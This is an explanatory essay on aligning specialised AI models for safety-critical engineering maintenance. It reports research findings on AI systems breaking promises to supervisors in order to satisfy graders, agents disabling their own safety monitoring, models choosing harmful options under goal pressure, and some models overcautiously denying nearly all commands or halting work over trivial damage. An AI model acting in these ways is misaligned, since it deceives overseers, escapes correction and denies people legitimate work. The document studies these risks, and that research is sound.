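# Aligning domain-specialised large models with human preferences and values in safety-critical engineering

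## Domain-specialised models and safety-critical engineering

A large model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, trained on a vast body of text, images or other data. The best-known kind, the large language model, learns to predict the next word of a text, and this training gives it enough general ability to answer questions and write documents and computer code. A domain-specialised model is a large model adapted to a single field.

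Safety-critical engineering, such as running a nuclear plant or maintaining aircraft, is work in which an error can cause death, injury or serious environmental damage. Companies and universities now build specialised models for this work, partly because manuals and fault records accumulate faster than people can read them and skilled technicians are scarce. A model that has learned from those records may still not behave as engineers, regulators and the public would want.

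Much of the work on building domain-specialised models is in prognostics and health management (PHM), the branch of engineering that monitors equipment for signs of failure. Li, Wang and Sun (2023), in *ChatGPT-Like Large-Scale Foundation Models for Prognostics and Health Management*, describe its three core tasks as detecting abnormal behaviour in a machine, diagnosing the cause and location of the fault, and estimating how long the machine has left before it fails. PHM mostly uses sensor data, such as vibration, temperature and pressure readings, along with manuals and repair logs.

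### How a general model becomes a specialist

Continued pretraining resumes a model's original training on text from a particular field, such as repair manuals. The model still learns to predict the next word, and the training can change every weight in the network. In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2025) did this at Hitachi with a small open model from Meta (three billion weights) and 206 million word fragments of text about car repair. They then tested the model on 876 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It got 23.5% right, worse than the original model's 27.1% and slightly worse than guessing, and it chose option C 868 times. Training on raw text had taught it to predict writing about cars without teaching it to answer questions about them.

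Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually instructions paired with good responses. This changes how the model replies as well as what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues used about 72,000 of these pairs, some 20,000 of them about cars, and then trained the model on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. Their model scored 45.3%, against 36.5% for Meta's own instruction-trained version of the same model.

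Changing every weight is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original table of weights W₀ and adds a correction made from two thin tables, B and A:

W′ = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r, the rank, is the width of the thin tables, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has m rows and n columns, training adjusts r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a rank of 32, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The original weights don't change, so removing the correction restores the general model.

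However, while the correction is switched on, it can alter behaviour well outside the field. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita, 2026) warns that training few weights does not guarantee that general abilities survive, although in its tests on financial headlines, training on the correct labels alone left them almost unchanged. The strength of the correction also matters. In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of two models on some 17,000 Portuguese reports from oil-well drilling, then applied the correction at between 10% and 100% of its strength. Both models answered best at less than full strength. For one, the similarity of its answers to reference answers rose from 63.2% at full strength to 68.5%. The researchers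 are concerned partly that raw field text may weaken a model's earlier training in following instructions, which is the source of much of its acceptable behaviour.

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. When someone asks a question, the system searches an index of the field's documents for similar passages and gives them to the model along with the question. *ARIA* (2026), which describes a teaching assistant for engineering courses, credits retrieval with keeping information current and letting a reader trace an answer to its source. Fine-tuning doesn't make answers traceable in this way, but it is good at absorbing a subject's terms and style, according to *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026). *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) identifies the search step as retrieval's weak point. If the search returns the wrong passage,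 such as last year's version of a plant's shutdown procedure, the model will quote it faithfully.

### Three designs for equipment maintenance

*An Outline of Prognostics and Health Management Large Model* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024), from a group at Beihang University in Beijing, sets out how large models might be used in PHM. It describes three designs, each more ambitious than the one before.

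The simplest specialised model for prognostics and health management (PHM) is a language model fine-tuned on PHM knowledge. It would answer questions from manuals, suggest diagnoses, help write code, draft documents such as test outlines and recommend maintenance. *PHM–GPT* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built along these lines. To let the model work with vibration data, software first turns each stretch of signal into a list of statistics, which the model reads as text. Trained on 15 public collections of bearing and gear data, the model named the right fault in 90.1% of test cases. It was much worse at explaining faults. In a comparison covering 50 cases, only 34.7% of the root causes it gave matched those that experts had identified.

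A more cautious arrangement keeps the existing diagnostic models and adds a language model. The diagnostic model processes the signals, while the language model contributes written knowledge and explains the results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, built such a system for metal-cutting machines. A conventional network classifies how worn the tool is. The language model then writes a report for the operator from a fixed record containing that classification, its confidence, a second model's output and a code for the recommended action. It has no access to the raw signal. Engineers with experience of such machines preferred these reports to ones from a fill-in template, but a better template closed most of the gap, which suggests that the language model added little. Tao and colleagues propose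 that the language model also recommend diagnostic algorithms and suggest new settings when accuracy drops. Its errors could then affect the diagnosis, which Chen and colleagues' design prevents.

The most ambitious approach is to design a large model for PHM from the ground up and train it on sensor data, images and text. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that these data are hard to get because companies guard them and each machine differs. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) go part of the way in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, though they still build on an existing language model. Their system reached 99.4% accuracy on a mixture of ten bearing datasets. On a machine absent from its training data, its accuracy was 20.3%, rising to 95.6% after they supplied five labelled examples of each condition. A plant may be unable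 to supply those examples for a failure it has never had.

### The vocabulary of safety, and what a model does in a plant

A hazard is a state that can lead to harm under some conditions. In a steam boiler, the main hazard is pressure above what the vessel can hold, which causes harm if the steel gives way while somebody is near. A safety function is an action that prevents the hazard or stops it from turning into harm. On the boiler, a sensor and a switch cut off the fuel when pressure passes a set limit, and a spring-loaded relief valve backs them up if they fail. Verification means checking that equipment meets its specification. For example, a technician applies a test pressure to the sensor and times how long the fuel valve takes to close. The hazards, safety functions and verification results all go into a safety case, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah,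 Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. In engineering the argument always concerns a stated use, so a case for running the boiler at 10 bar does not cover running it at 15.

A specialised model could enter this picture in several ways, and the stakes differ.

- **Advice.** A technician asks why the fuel valve closes slowly, and the model suggests a cause. The technician can go and look at the valve.
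- **Drafting.** The model writes the procedure for testing the cut-off. If it leaves out a step, every later test will leave it out too, until someone notices.
- **Analysis.** The model reads months of sensor data and concludes that the pressure sensor is sound. If the plant then cancels an inspection on the strength of that conclusion, nobody is left to find the error.
- **Control.** The model opens and closes the fuel valve itself, and a mistake takes effect before anyone has read anything.

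The order is only a rough guide to danger. A model that controls a fuel valve with a working relief valve behind it may be safer than one whose analysis leads plant operators to stop testing the relief valve. Most of the applications that Tao and colleagues list are advice, drafting or analysis, but their list also includes "maintenance decision-making", which can determine whether a safety function gets repaired.

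### Alignment, and three ways to be harmed

Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what the relevant people want and value, as distinct from what the model can do. People's preferences, meaning what they choose or approve when asked, can conflict with their values, meaning what they hold important. For example, a shift manager behind on production may well approve an answer that keeps the boiler running until the weekend, but would also sincerely say that no amount of production is worth an injury. A model trained on such approvals would learn the manager's preference for keeping the boiler running rather than the importance they place on safety.

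Suppose the model reports a drifting pressure sensor as sound. It may be unable to distinguish drift from normal variation, it may detect the drift but give a reassuring answer because its training rewarded such answers, or someone who wanted to skip the test may have instructed it to produce an excuse. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call these sources of harm mistakes, misalignment and misuse, respectively. They add a fourth, structural risk, for harm that arises among many people and systems with no single one at fault. The sensor report is the same in the first three cases, but better training data would help only with the mistake. Misalignment calls for changing what the training rewards, and misuse calls for limiting which users may make which requests.

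Their example of a mistake is an AI system running a power grid that doesn't know a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. They then leave mistakes out of their plan because testing and other ordinary safety practices should make severe harm from them very unlikely. However, they define severe harm as harm to humanity as a whole. A boiler accident that kills two people falls far below that threshold, so their argument doesn't apply to an industrial plant, and mistakes remain central to the problem for engineers.

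### The guarantee that Tao and colleagues do not give

Near the end of their outline, Tao and colleagues warn that a PHM model's output "cannot guarantee alignment with human preferences and values" and that even a highly capable model might produce harmful or fictitious content. Their main worry is hallucination, meaning output that contradicts existing sources or that no source can confirm. Such output may look credible but be wholly inconsistent with the characteristics of the actual system, and they call the possible result catastrophic. In the terms above, they treat factual error and misalignment as one problem. A false diagnosis may be a plain mistake, and correcting it would not show that the model has the right priorities.

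For critical systems, they see more human oversight and expert assessment as the current solution, but ask how anyone would trace an output to its origin in future, fully automated uses. They propose reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and concede that it leaves the model's reasoning hard to interpret. They also want existing specialised methods to keep running alongside the large model, because on critical tasks its output might fall far short of expert knowledge and endanger the people operating the equipment. They add that nobody should act on the model's output alone before thorough validation.

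The outline dates from 2024 and was published in *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing* in 2025. Tao and colleagues built no model and ran no experiments for it, so they did not measure how often output goes wrong or test any remedy. Kumar and colleagues, who did build a model, also write that continued pretraining and fine-tuning "do not guarantee" outputs that match human preferences, so they added preference training. They used a general-purpose collection of preferences, with no rankings of car-repair answers by mechanics, and leave a car-repair version to future work.

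Engineers and researchers disagree about how to fill the gap. One proposal is to train the model on expert judgement until good engineers would approve its answers. Another is to treat the model as untrustworthy and build safeguards around it that block or contain bad output. A third would let the model suggest anything but require a qualified engineer to approve each suggestion before it takes effect. The most restrictive proposal would keep the model out of safety decisions altogether.

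## Why competence in a field does not guarantee alignment

All four proposals assume that skill in a field does not bring alignment with it. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. Repair logs record good practice, but they also record postponed inspections and excuses for postponing them. A model that predicts the logs well has learned to produce both the good practice and the bad. Later training rewards answers that score well, whether the score comes from an answer key, a program or a person's rating. The model learns safety only as far as the text or the score reflects it.

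A model can learn a safety rule without learning to follow it. If a technician asks whether they can bypass a guard switch, the model may correctly answer no, because the manuals prohibit it. If the technician instead asks for the quickest way to finish the job, whether the model suggests the bypass depends on which responses earned high scores in training. Those scores only approximate what people value. The two may differ only in rare cases, but in safety work rare cases cause most of the harm.

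### A thousand vibration alerts

Suppose a monitoring system raises 1,000 vibration alerts on a plant's pumps, and a model must recommend an inspection or no action for each one. Each alert has a 1% chance of reflecting a real fault. An inspection costs 5,000 and always finds the fault if there is one. A missed fault costs 2,000,000. These figures are invented.

A model that always answers "no action" is right 99% of the time, but it misses ten faults on average, at a cost of 20 million. Inspecting everything costs 5 million, although that policy would score 1% on simple accuracy.

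To find the point at which an inspection pays, let p be the probability that an alert is real. Inspecting costs 5,000, and doing nothing costs p × 2,000,000 on average, so inspection is cheaper when

p > 5,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

An accuracy score counts a wasted inspection and a missed fault as one error each. If an inspection costs 5,000 and a missed fault costs 2 million, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 0.25%. A model trained to maximise accuracy will recommend one only above 50%, a threshold 200 times too high, even if it estimates every probability perfectly. A less accurate model can be far better. In 1,000 cases with ten faults, a model that never recommends an inspection is right 99% of the time, but the missed faults cost 20 million. A model that catches nine of the faults and raises 49 false alarms is right 95% of the time, and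 its 58 inspections and one missed fault cost 2.29 million.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, asked four small open models whether to allow or deny commands to industrial controllers, the computers that run machines. When the models saw only the text of each command, one denied everything and scored 66%, because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe. Another allowed everything and scored 34%. Neither could tell safe cases from unsafe ones, and a test with mostly safe cases would have reversed their ranking.

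Putting a price on a missed fault is reasonable if the fault only wrecks a pump, but many engineers refuse to do it when the fault could injure somebody. The person who gets hurt is rarely the one who saved the 5,000, and never agreed to the trade. The estimates are also too imprecise to base that decision on, because nobody can tell a 0.2% chance from a 0.3% chance using records of ten faults, yet the recommendation changes between them. And once an injury has a price, a plant short of money can treat it as an ordinary expense.

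Transport ministries in Britain and the United States, however, do publish a monetary value for preventing a death and use it to compare projects. British courts take a middle course. Since a 1949 case over a miner's death, they have held that an employer must reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" means ten times, the threshold in the example falls from 0.25% to 0.025%. An engineer who rejects prices altogether might require an inspection after every alert on a machine that people work beside, and consider cost only for other machines. All of these policies are compatible with the same sensor data, so skill at reading vibration does not determine which one a model should follow.

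### Whose preferences count

Tao and colleagues' warning doesn't specify whose "human preferences and values" it means. The people affected by a machine want different things from the same alert. Operating crews lose time and sleep to false alarms. The owner pays for inspections and lost production. The designer wants the plant to run the machine within its design limits, and may face claims if it fails while operating within them. A regulator must answer for an accident but not for an unnecessary inspection. People living nearby could be hurt in an accident but never see the alert.

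Developers are likely to ask crews to rate the model's advice, because crews are easy to reach and know the machine best. However, training on crews' approval could unintentionally teach a model to suppress alarms, even if every rating is honest. Suppose crew members rate each recommendation at the end of a shift. When the model recommends inspecting a pump, they open it and find nothing 99 times out of 100, so they rate the advice poorly. When it recommends no action, nothing happens that shift and they rate it well. A pump with a real fault may run for months before it fails, and by then nobody goes back to change the rating. Developers then use the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The reward model would score recommending no action above recommending an inspection, so the specialised model would learn to give fewer warnings.

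Crews have good reason to dislike false alarms. Too many can hide a real one, and a tool that filters them well makes a plant safer. But crews rating a model at the end of a shift can't tell whether it is filtering well or just raising fewer alarms, real ones included. Asking the owner as well would not help much, because the owner also sees the savings long before the failure.

One defensible arrangement lets the people who could be injured, or a regulator acting for them, set limits that nobody else can trade away, and lets crews and owners decide within those limits. The drawback is that regulators know a particular pump less well than the people who run it, so some of their limits will be wrong for it.

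### Knowing a rule and acting on it

Several experiments have compared what models recognise as harmful with what they choose. In *ManagerBench*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) gave leading models management decisions with two options. One option met a business target but hurt people, while the other was safe but missed the target. Language models wrote the scenarios, which covered fields including manufacturing, construction and transport, and 25 people checked a sample.

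The models broadly agreed with the human raters about which option was more harmful, but the share of cases in which they avoided that option ranged from 7% to 96%. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, rated the harmful options most severely but chose them most often, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated them most leniently and chose them least often. However, in a control set where the only damage was to cheap, replaceable objects, Sonnet 4 took the productive option just 13% of the time. In a plant, this would mean halting a production line to avoid minor damage.

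These choices were also easy to change. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to achieve the goal because nothing else mattered, the rate at which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harm fell from 56% to under 1%. Production managers give milder versions of that instruction every day. However, the test allowed only two options, so a model could not propose a third, such as slowing the line. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier.

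*SafePro* (2026) reports the same pattern in agents (models that take actions through software). The underlying models could identify unsafe instructions when asked to judge them, but made poor use of that ability when carrying instructions out. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites ODCV-Bench, a test that pressures agents to hit performance targets. The tested models recognised their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5% of cases.

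Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open models. They presented the same simulated office task in two ways, asking the model either to judge whether an action was allowed or to choose its next action. Even while the model was choosing, its internal state still carried information about whether the action broke the rules. The researchers then altered that state to push the model's judgement towards "block". This shifted the judgement strongly, but its effect on the model's preferred action was only 1% to 4% of the effect of targeting the action directly. If this holds elsewhere, making a model better at recognising hazards may do little to change what it does. However, the rules in these tasks concerned matters such as file access and consent, not physical danger from machinery.

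In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a classifier read the internal state of a small model to separate hazardous medical cases from harmless ones. Given one of each, it would rank the hazardous case higher about 98% of the time, but the model's written answers caught only 45% of the hazards. The paper treats the difference as a gap between knowledge and action. There may be a simpler explanation, because the two figures measure different things. A model can rank cases well and still miss most hazards if it warns only when it is nearly certain, which is the fault of the accuracy-trained model in the vibration example.

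Some newer models contradict themselves less. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined about 16,800 cases in which a model made substantive use of a software tool. In 8.6% of them, the model acted harmfully while refusing or objecting in words. The rate was 50% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, but three recent models never did this. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found this contradiction in only 0.1% of its cases and suggests that models from mid-2026 may have improved. However, before it added any safeguard, 10.6% of its agents' actions were unsafe, and the agents took those actions without objecting.

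### Pursuing the score

A model may also learn to pursue the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about the grader, meaning whatever scores its output. This is hard to detect because the model behaves just like a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

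The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards some feature of the output, and another authority, such as the company's leadership, that wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The researchers then compared how often each copy produced the feature:

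gap = (rate when the grader wants the feature) − (rate when the other authority wants it)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The beliefs were put into the model's training rather than stated in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test.

They applied this method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, using versions that had received no safety training. On neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences among other authorities changed comparatively little. In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports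 that a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

In maintenance, a grader might compare the model's diagnosis with the fault recorded on the closed work order. A reward-seeking model would then predict what the technician will write, even when the technician writes "no fault found" only because it is the end of a long shift. The model would also pass any acceptance test that used the same records.

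In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out routine work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought this behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but could not yet explain it satisfactorily.

These findings come from general models and apply unevenly to engineering tools. Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and limit their claims to the kind of task they tested. That run repeatedly rewarded the model for satisfying automated graders. Many specialised models learn mainly from labelled faults and example answers, so they are less likely to form beliefs about a grader. However, their developers usually start from a general model that may already have such tendencies, and specialising it could weaken its alignment further.

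What a tool can do probably matters more than its subject. A classifier that picks one of ten fault codes cannot break a promise or switch off a monitor, though its threshold can still be wrong. A model that drafts test procedures can leave out steps that its graders never check. An agent that can edit alarm settings and close work orders has much the same opportunities as the agents at OpenAI, so the evidence from general models is a serious warning for tools of that kind.

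### Do engineering standards leave room for misalignment?

Many engineers would reply that their field settled most questions of value long ago. For example, committees of engineers, owners and regulators debated the margin between a vessel's working pressure and its burst pressure, and the pressure code now fixes it. A specialised model that applies the code inherits their decision. It has a narrow task and few permitted actions, so it has little room to be misaligned, and its failures usually come from a missing fact or a bad inference. On this view, developers should spend their money on data and testing.

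Standards can settle even painful trade-offs. For example, an ordinary pump motor has protection that stops it before it overheats, but North American codes let a fire pump's motor run until it destroys itself, because people may be depending on the water.

The controller experiment supports this reply. Taukoor and colleagues built 15 pairs of cases in which the same command is safe in one state of the machine and unsafe in another. For example, an operator may set a machine to 100 revolutions per minute when the light beam guarding it is clear, but not when something blocks the beam. A model that is given only the command cannot tell the two cases apart. If it answers "allow" with probability q, it gets the safe case right with probability q and the unsafe case right with probability 1 − q, so it averages q + (1 − q) = 1 correct answer per pair, whatever its values.

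Adding the safety rules to the input did not help, because the models still lacked the reading from the light beam. When the researchers also supplied the machine's state, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. The earlier answers might have made one model seem reckless and another obstructive, but the main problem was missing information. It was not the only problem, since the model that scored zero still denied 94% of commands when it had all the facts. The test was small, the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves, and no machine carried out the commands.

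In each of those cases a rule settles the answer, but a plant's rules can also conflict. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, one running and one on standby. One site rule requires a monthly test of the standby pump, which takes it out of service for a few hours. Another forbids taking a pump out of service while the other shows signs of a fault. If the running pump starts to vibrate on the day the test is due, the plant has to break one of these rules, and both exist to protect people. Some sites will have a further rule for this situation, and a model that gets it wrong there has made an error. Without such a rule, the answer depends on whether an untested standby pump is worse than a few hours with no standby. A model trained on past decisions would copy whatever earlier managers preferred, including any reluctance to stop production.

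Standards may also fail to cover things that a model can detect. A model might find a pattern in a pump's sound that preceded failure in 3 of 200 earlier cases, while every reading stays within its limits. If no standard requires anyone to act on that pattern, the model could comply with every standard without reporting it. Given the costs in the vibration example, it should recommend an inspection, because a 1.5% chance of failure is six times the threshold.

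Other standards leave the decision to the engineer. ISO 20816, the international standard for judging machine vibration, sorts readings into four zones. A machine in the third zone is unfit for long-term continuous running, but may generally run for a limited period until there is a suitable opportunity to repair it. The engineer has to judge whether a shutdown planned for six weeks' time is soon enough. A good engineer will consider how fast the vibration is growing, what would happen if the machine failed and who works beside it. The crew and the owner both have reasons to wait, so a model trained on their approval will tend to recommend waiting.

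The argument from standards is therefore convincing for interlocks and fixed limits, where a wrong answer nearly always comes from a mistake rather than misplaced priorities, and the first remedy is better information. It is much weaker for deciding when to repair a machine, where to set an alarm and what to inspect. These are among the decisions developers most want the models to help with, and a model could favour production in all of them while still complying with every standard.

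## Training the model on engineers' judgements and rules

Proponents of building values into the model start with the decisions that standards leave open. An experienced engineer can often tell that six weeks is too long to leave a noisy bearing, yet be unable to state a rule for it. Without a stated rule, nobody can program a filter to make that judgement. But the engineer can compare two answers and pick the better one. Proponents argue that a model trained on thousands of these choices will apply the engineer's priorities to every task, including ones its developers did not foresee.

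*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which five chatbots wrote safety-critical code with explicit instructions to follow MISRA C++, a widely used set of coding rules. None complied fully. Current models write much better code, so the result shows only that instructions don't guarantee compliance.

In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) found that using human feedback from the start of pretraining tends to work better than leaving it until fine-tuning. Few engineering firms can afford to pretrain a model, though, so in practice they add engineers' values after most of the model's behaviour is in place.

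### Learning from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) divides it into three stages. Developers fine-tune the model on good example answers, train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, and then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Comparisons help because, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, what makes an answer good is often hard to spell out in examples.

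Write r(A) for the reward model's score for answer A. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores fit the engineers' choices as well as possible under the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows.

Suppose a pump's bearing has warmed by 8°C in a week but is still below its alarm temperature, and the next planned shutdown is six weeks away. Answer A advises taking a vibration reading today and names a temperature at which to stop the pump. Answer B notes that the bearing is within limits and advises running on. An engineer prefers A, but the reward model currently scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.0. It therefore gives the engineer's choice a probability of only

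σ(0.4 − 1.0) = 1/(1 + e^0.6) = 0.35.

Training reduces the loss −ln P, which is 1.04 here, by raising A's score and lowering B's. If the scores reach 1.5 and 0.1, the probability becomes σ(1.4) = 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. After many such comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no engineer has seen. No particular score means "safe", because the loss depends only on the differences between scores and adding ten to every score would not change it. If both answers were dangerous, the engineer would still have to prefer one of them.

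In the last stage, the main model is trained to maximise the average of

r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y and π₀(y) is the probability before this stage began. The second term penalises drift from the starting point. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) explains it as a guard against over-optimisation, in which a model finds answers that score well but that people would not actually like.

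The strength of the penalty, β, determines how far the reward scores shift the model from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of A against B are the original odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the model originally gave A 20% of the time. With the scores above, it would give A 50% of the time if β is 1, 80% if β is 0.5, and almost always if β is 0.1. A weak penalty lets the engineers' judgement override the original behaviour, but it also lets any mistake in the reward model override it.

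### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. At the optimum just described, a high reward for an answer always goes with a large rise in its probability:

r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant.

The constant is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when they are compared. Putting this expression into the preference formula gives a loss that developers can use to train the main model directly:

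L = −ln σ(β{ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − ln[π(B)/π₀(B)]}).

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.5, if training raises the probability of A from 20% to 40% and lowers that of B from 80% to 60%, the loss falls to 0.48.

DPO is simpler than full RLHF and needs less computing power. Kumar and colleagues at Hitachi, whose car-repair model appeared earlier, ran it on two consumer graphics cards. But basic DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas a reward model can score new answers as the main model changes. DPO also leaves developers without a separate reward model to test on known hazards.

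### A limit on average harm

Both methods reduce everything to one score, so a clear and helpful answer can make up for some danger. Constrained training keeps the two apart. It maximises average helpfulness, r, while a separate harm score, c, stays below a limit, d:

maximise the average of r(y), subject to the average of c(y) ≤ d.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) sets up the problem this way and aligns the model in steps. Under certain assumptions, the paper proves a bound on how far the trained model will exceed the limit. In tests on Alpaca-7B, a small general model, the method improved on earlier ones in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

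However, the limit applies to average harm, so a model can meet it and still occasionally give advice that could kill someone. Suppose such advice scores 100 for harm, trivially bad advice scores 1, and the limit is 0.01. A model that gives potentially lethal advice once in 10,000 answers and is otherwise harmless averages exactly 0.01 and passes, as does one that gives trivially bad advice once in 100 answers. If a company asks 50,000 questions a year, the first model will give about five potentially lethal answers. A test of 1,000 questions would probably not reveal the problem, since the chance of seeing no such answer is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

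Developers could instead limit the probability of a severely harmful answer, or the average harm of the worst 1% of answers. Either would be closer to what engineers mean by a limit. But both require a harm-scoring model that can detect lethal advice, and developers have few examples to train one on.

### Training on written rules

Rules take less work to collect than comparisons, because a few people can write them once. In Constitutional AI, a method that Srivastava and Aggarwal describe, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then learns from the results. Mu et al. (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, have a language model grade each answer against short rules, for example that a refusal should not be judgemental. The F1 score, which falls if either safety or usefulness suffers, was 97.1 for training on these grades and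 91.7 for training on human feedback. The rules mostly concerned when and how to refuse, and developers can state those preferences exactly.

In engineering, it is often hard to know which of many rules applies. Akatsuka, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule-Guided Language Model Alignment for Text Generation Management in Industrial Use Cases*, studied this problem in a model that recommends car repairs. They used a deliberately simple method to choose safety rules for each training question, generated answers that applied those rules, and trained the model on the answers. The method sometimes missed a rule, but the trained model did better than the method alone, which suggests that it had learned something about when rules apply. For example, a model might learn from brake jobs that a technician should support a raised car on stands, and then include the same warning for an exhaust job.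 This is evidence for the proponents' claim that training can cover cases nobody listed. But a model could also learn to omit rules that apply, because some of the training answers did.

Software can supply the judgements where the rules are precise enough to check automatically. In *CertiCoder*, Gou, Yao and colleagues use a tool to check generated code against individual MISRA C rules, and train the model on the contrast between code that passes a rule and code that breaks it. They point out that code may compile and pass its tests and still break these rules, so rewarding the model only for working code would not teach it the rules.

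An organisation's rules may also conflict with each other, as with the two cooling pumps described earlier. *Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting each organisation tune a model to its own values and regulations, including how to handle conflicts between them. Its worked example is an office chatbot that follows a company's conduct guidelines. A plant could use the same approach, but someone there would first have to decide which rule takes priority.

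### Rewards from simulators and design codes

Training needs no rater when a program can check whether an answer is right. *AutoRule* (2025) notes that such checks work well for mathematics and computer code, but that preferences are much harder to turn into checks. Engineering involves both checkable answers and preferences.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for days when utilities switch off power lines to avoid starting wildfires. Operators may then switch off up to three more lines to relieve the remaining grid. The model first learned to imitate an optimiser that uses simplified physics. The researchers then had it generate several plans for each scenario, used simulated voltages instead of engineers' judgements to rank them, and trained it with DPO on 440 pairs of better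 and worse plans.

Before training, the full power-flow calculation failed in half of the scenarios, which usually means the plan is unworkable. After training, it failed in fewer than one in ten. DPO also improved the median voltage score, but the worst scores remained bad. The voltage comparison covered only scenarios in which every trained system's plan gave a working power flow, so it excluded the failures. The calculation failed least often for plans from a small conventional neural network.

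The voltage score also contains a value judgement. It adds up how far each point on the grid is from its nominal voltage, so ten points that are each 1% off, which operators would normally accept, count the same as one point that is 10% off, which could damage equipment. Chehade and Zhu's formula allows a tolerance band and a heavier penalty for large deviations, but they used neither in these tests.

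Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scientific Modeling*, train a model to write programs that simulate buildings in earthquakes. Correct formatting accounts for 5% of the reward, logical completeness for 25%, and the result of running the program for 70%. If the program runs, this last part depends on the building's fundamental period, which is the time it takes to sway back and forth once. The period depends on mass and stiffness, so a building can have the right period and still be too weak. In the paper's test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not have this training, was able within five attempts to produce a program that ran in 80% of cases, but one that met the requirements for both period and engineering compliance in only 18%.

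How a reward combines its parts also matters. Under Jiang and colleagues' weighted sum, a program can receive up to 30% of the reward for format and completeness even if its physics is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) multiplies the parts instead, so a program that crashes or returns invalid numbers receives no reward. An engineer who thinks nothing can make up for a failed safety check would choose multiplication.

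Reward designers also have to anticipate loopholes. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) trains a model to build machines in a game, using rewards such as how far a machine travels or throws a boulder. The throwing reward needed extra constraints to penalise machines that rolled or carried the boulder, which a person would know is not throwing.

For much of engineering, fast checks do not exist yet. Song (2026), in *Engineering as Code*, attributes this to how engineers record designs. A 3D model of a building shows that a pipe passes through a wall, but not whether the designer intended it, so checking software reports a clash either way. Song proposes a text format in which designers declare the intended connections. Song's prototype checks 64 rules for a rack of telecoms equipment in under 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough for training, although a rack is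 far simpler than a chemical plant.

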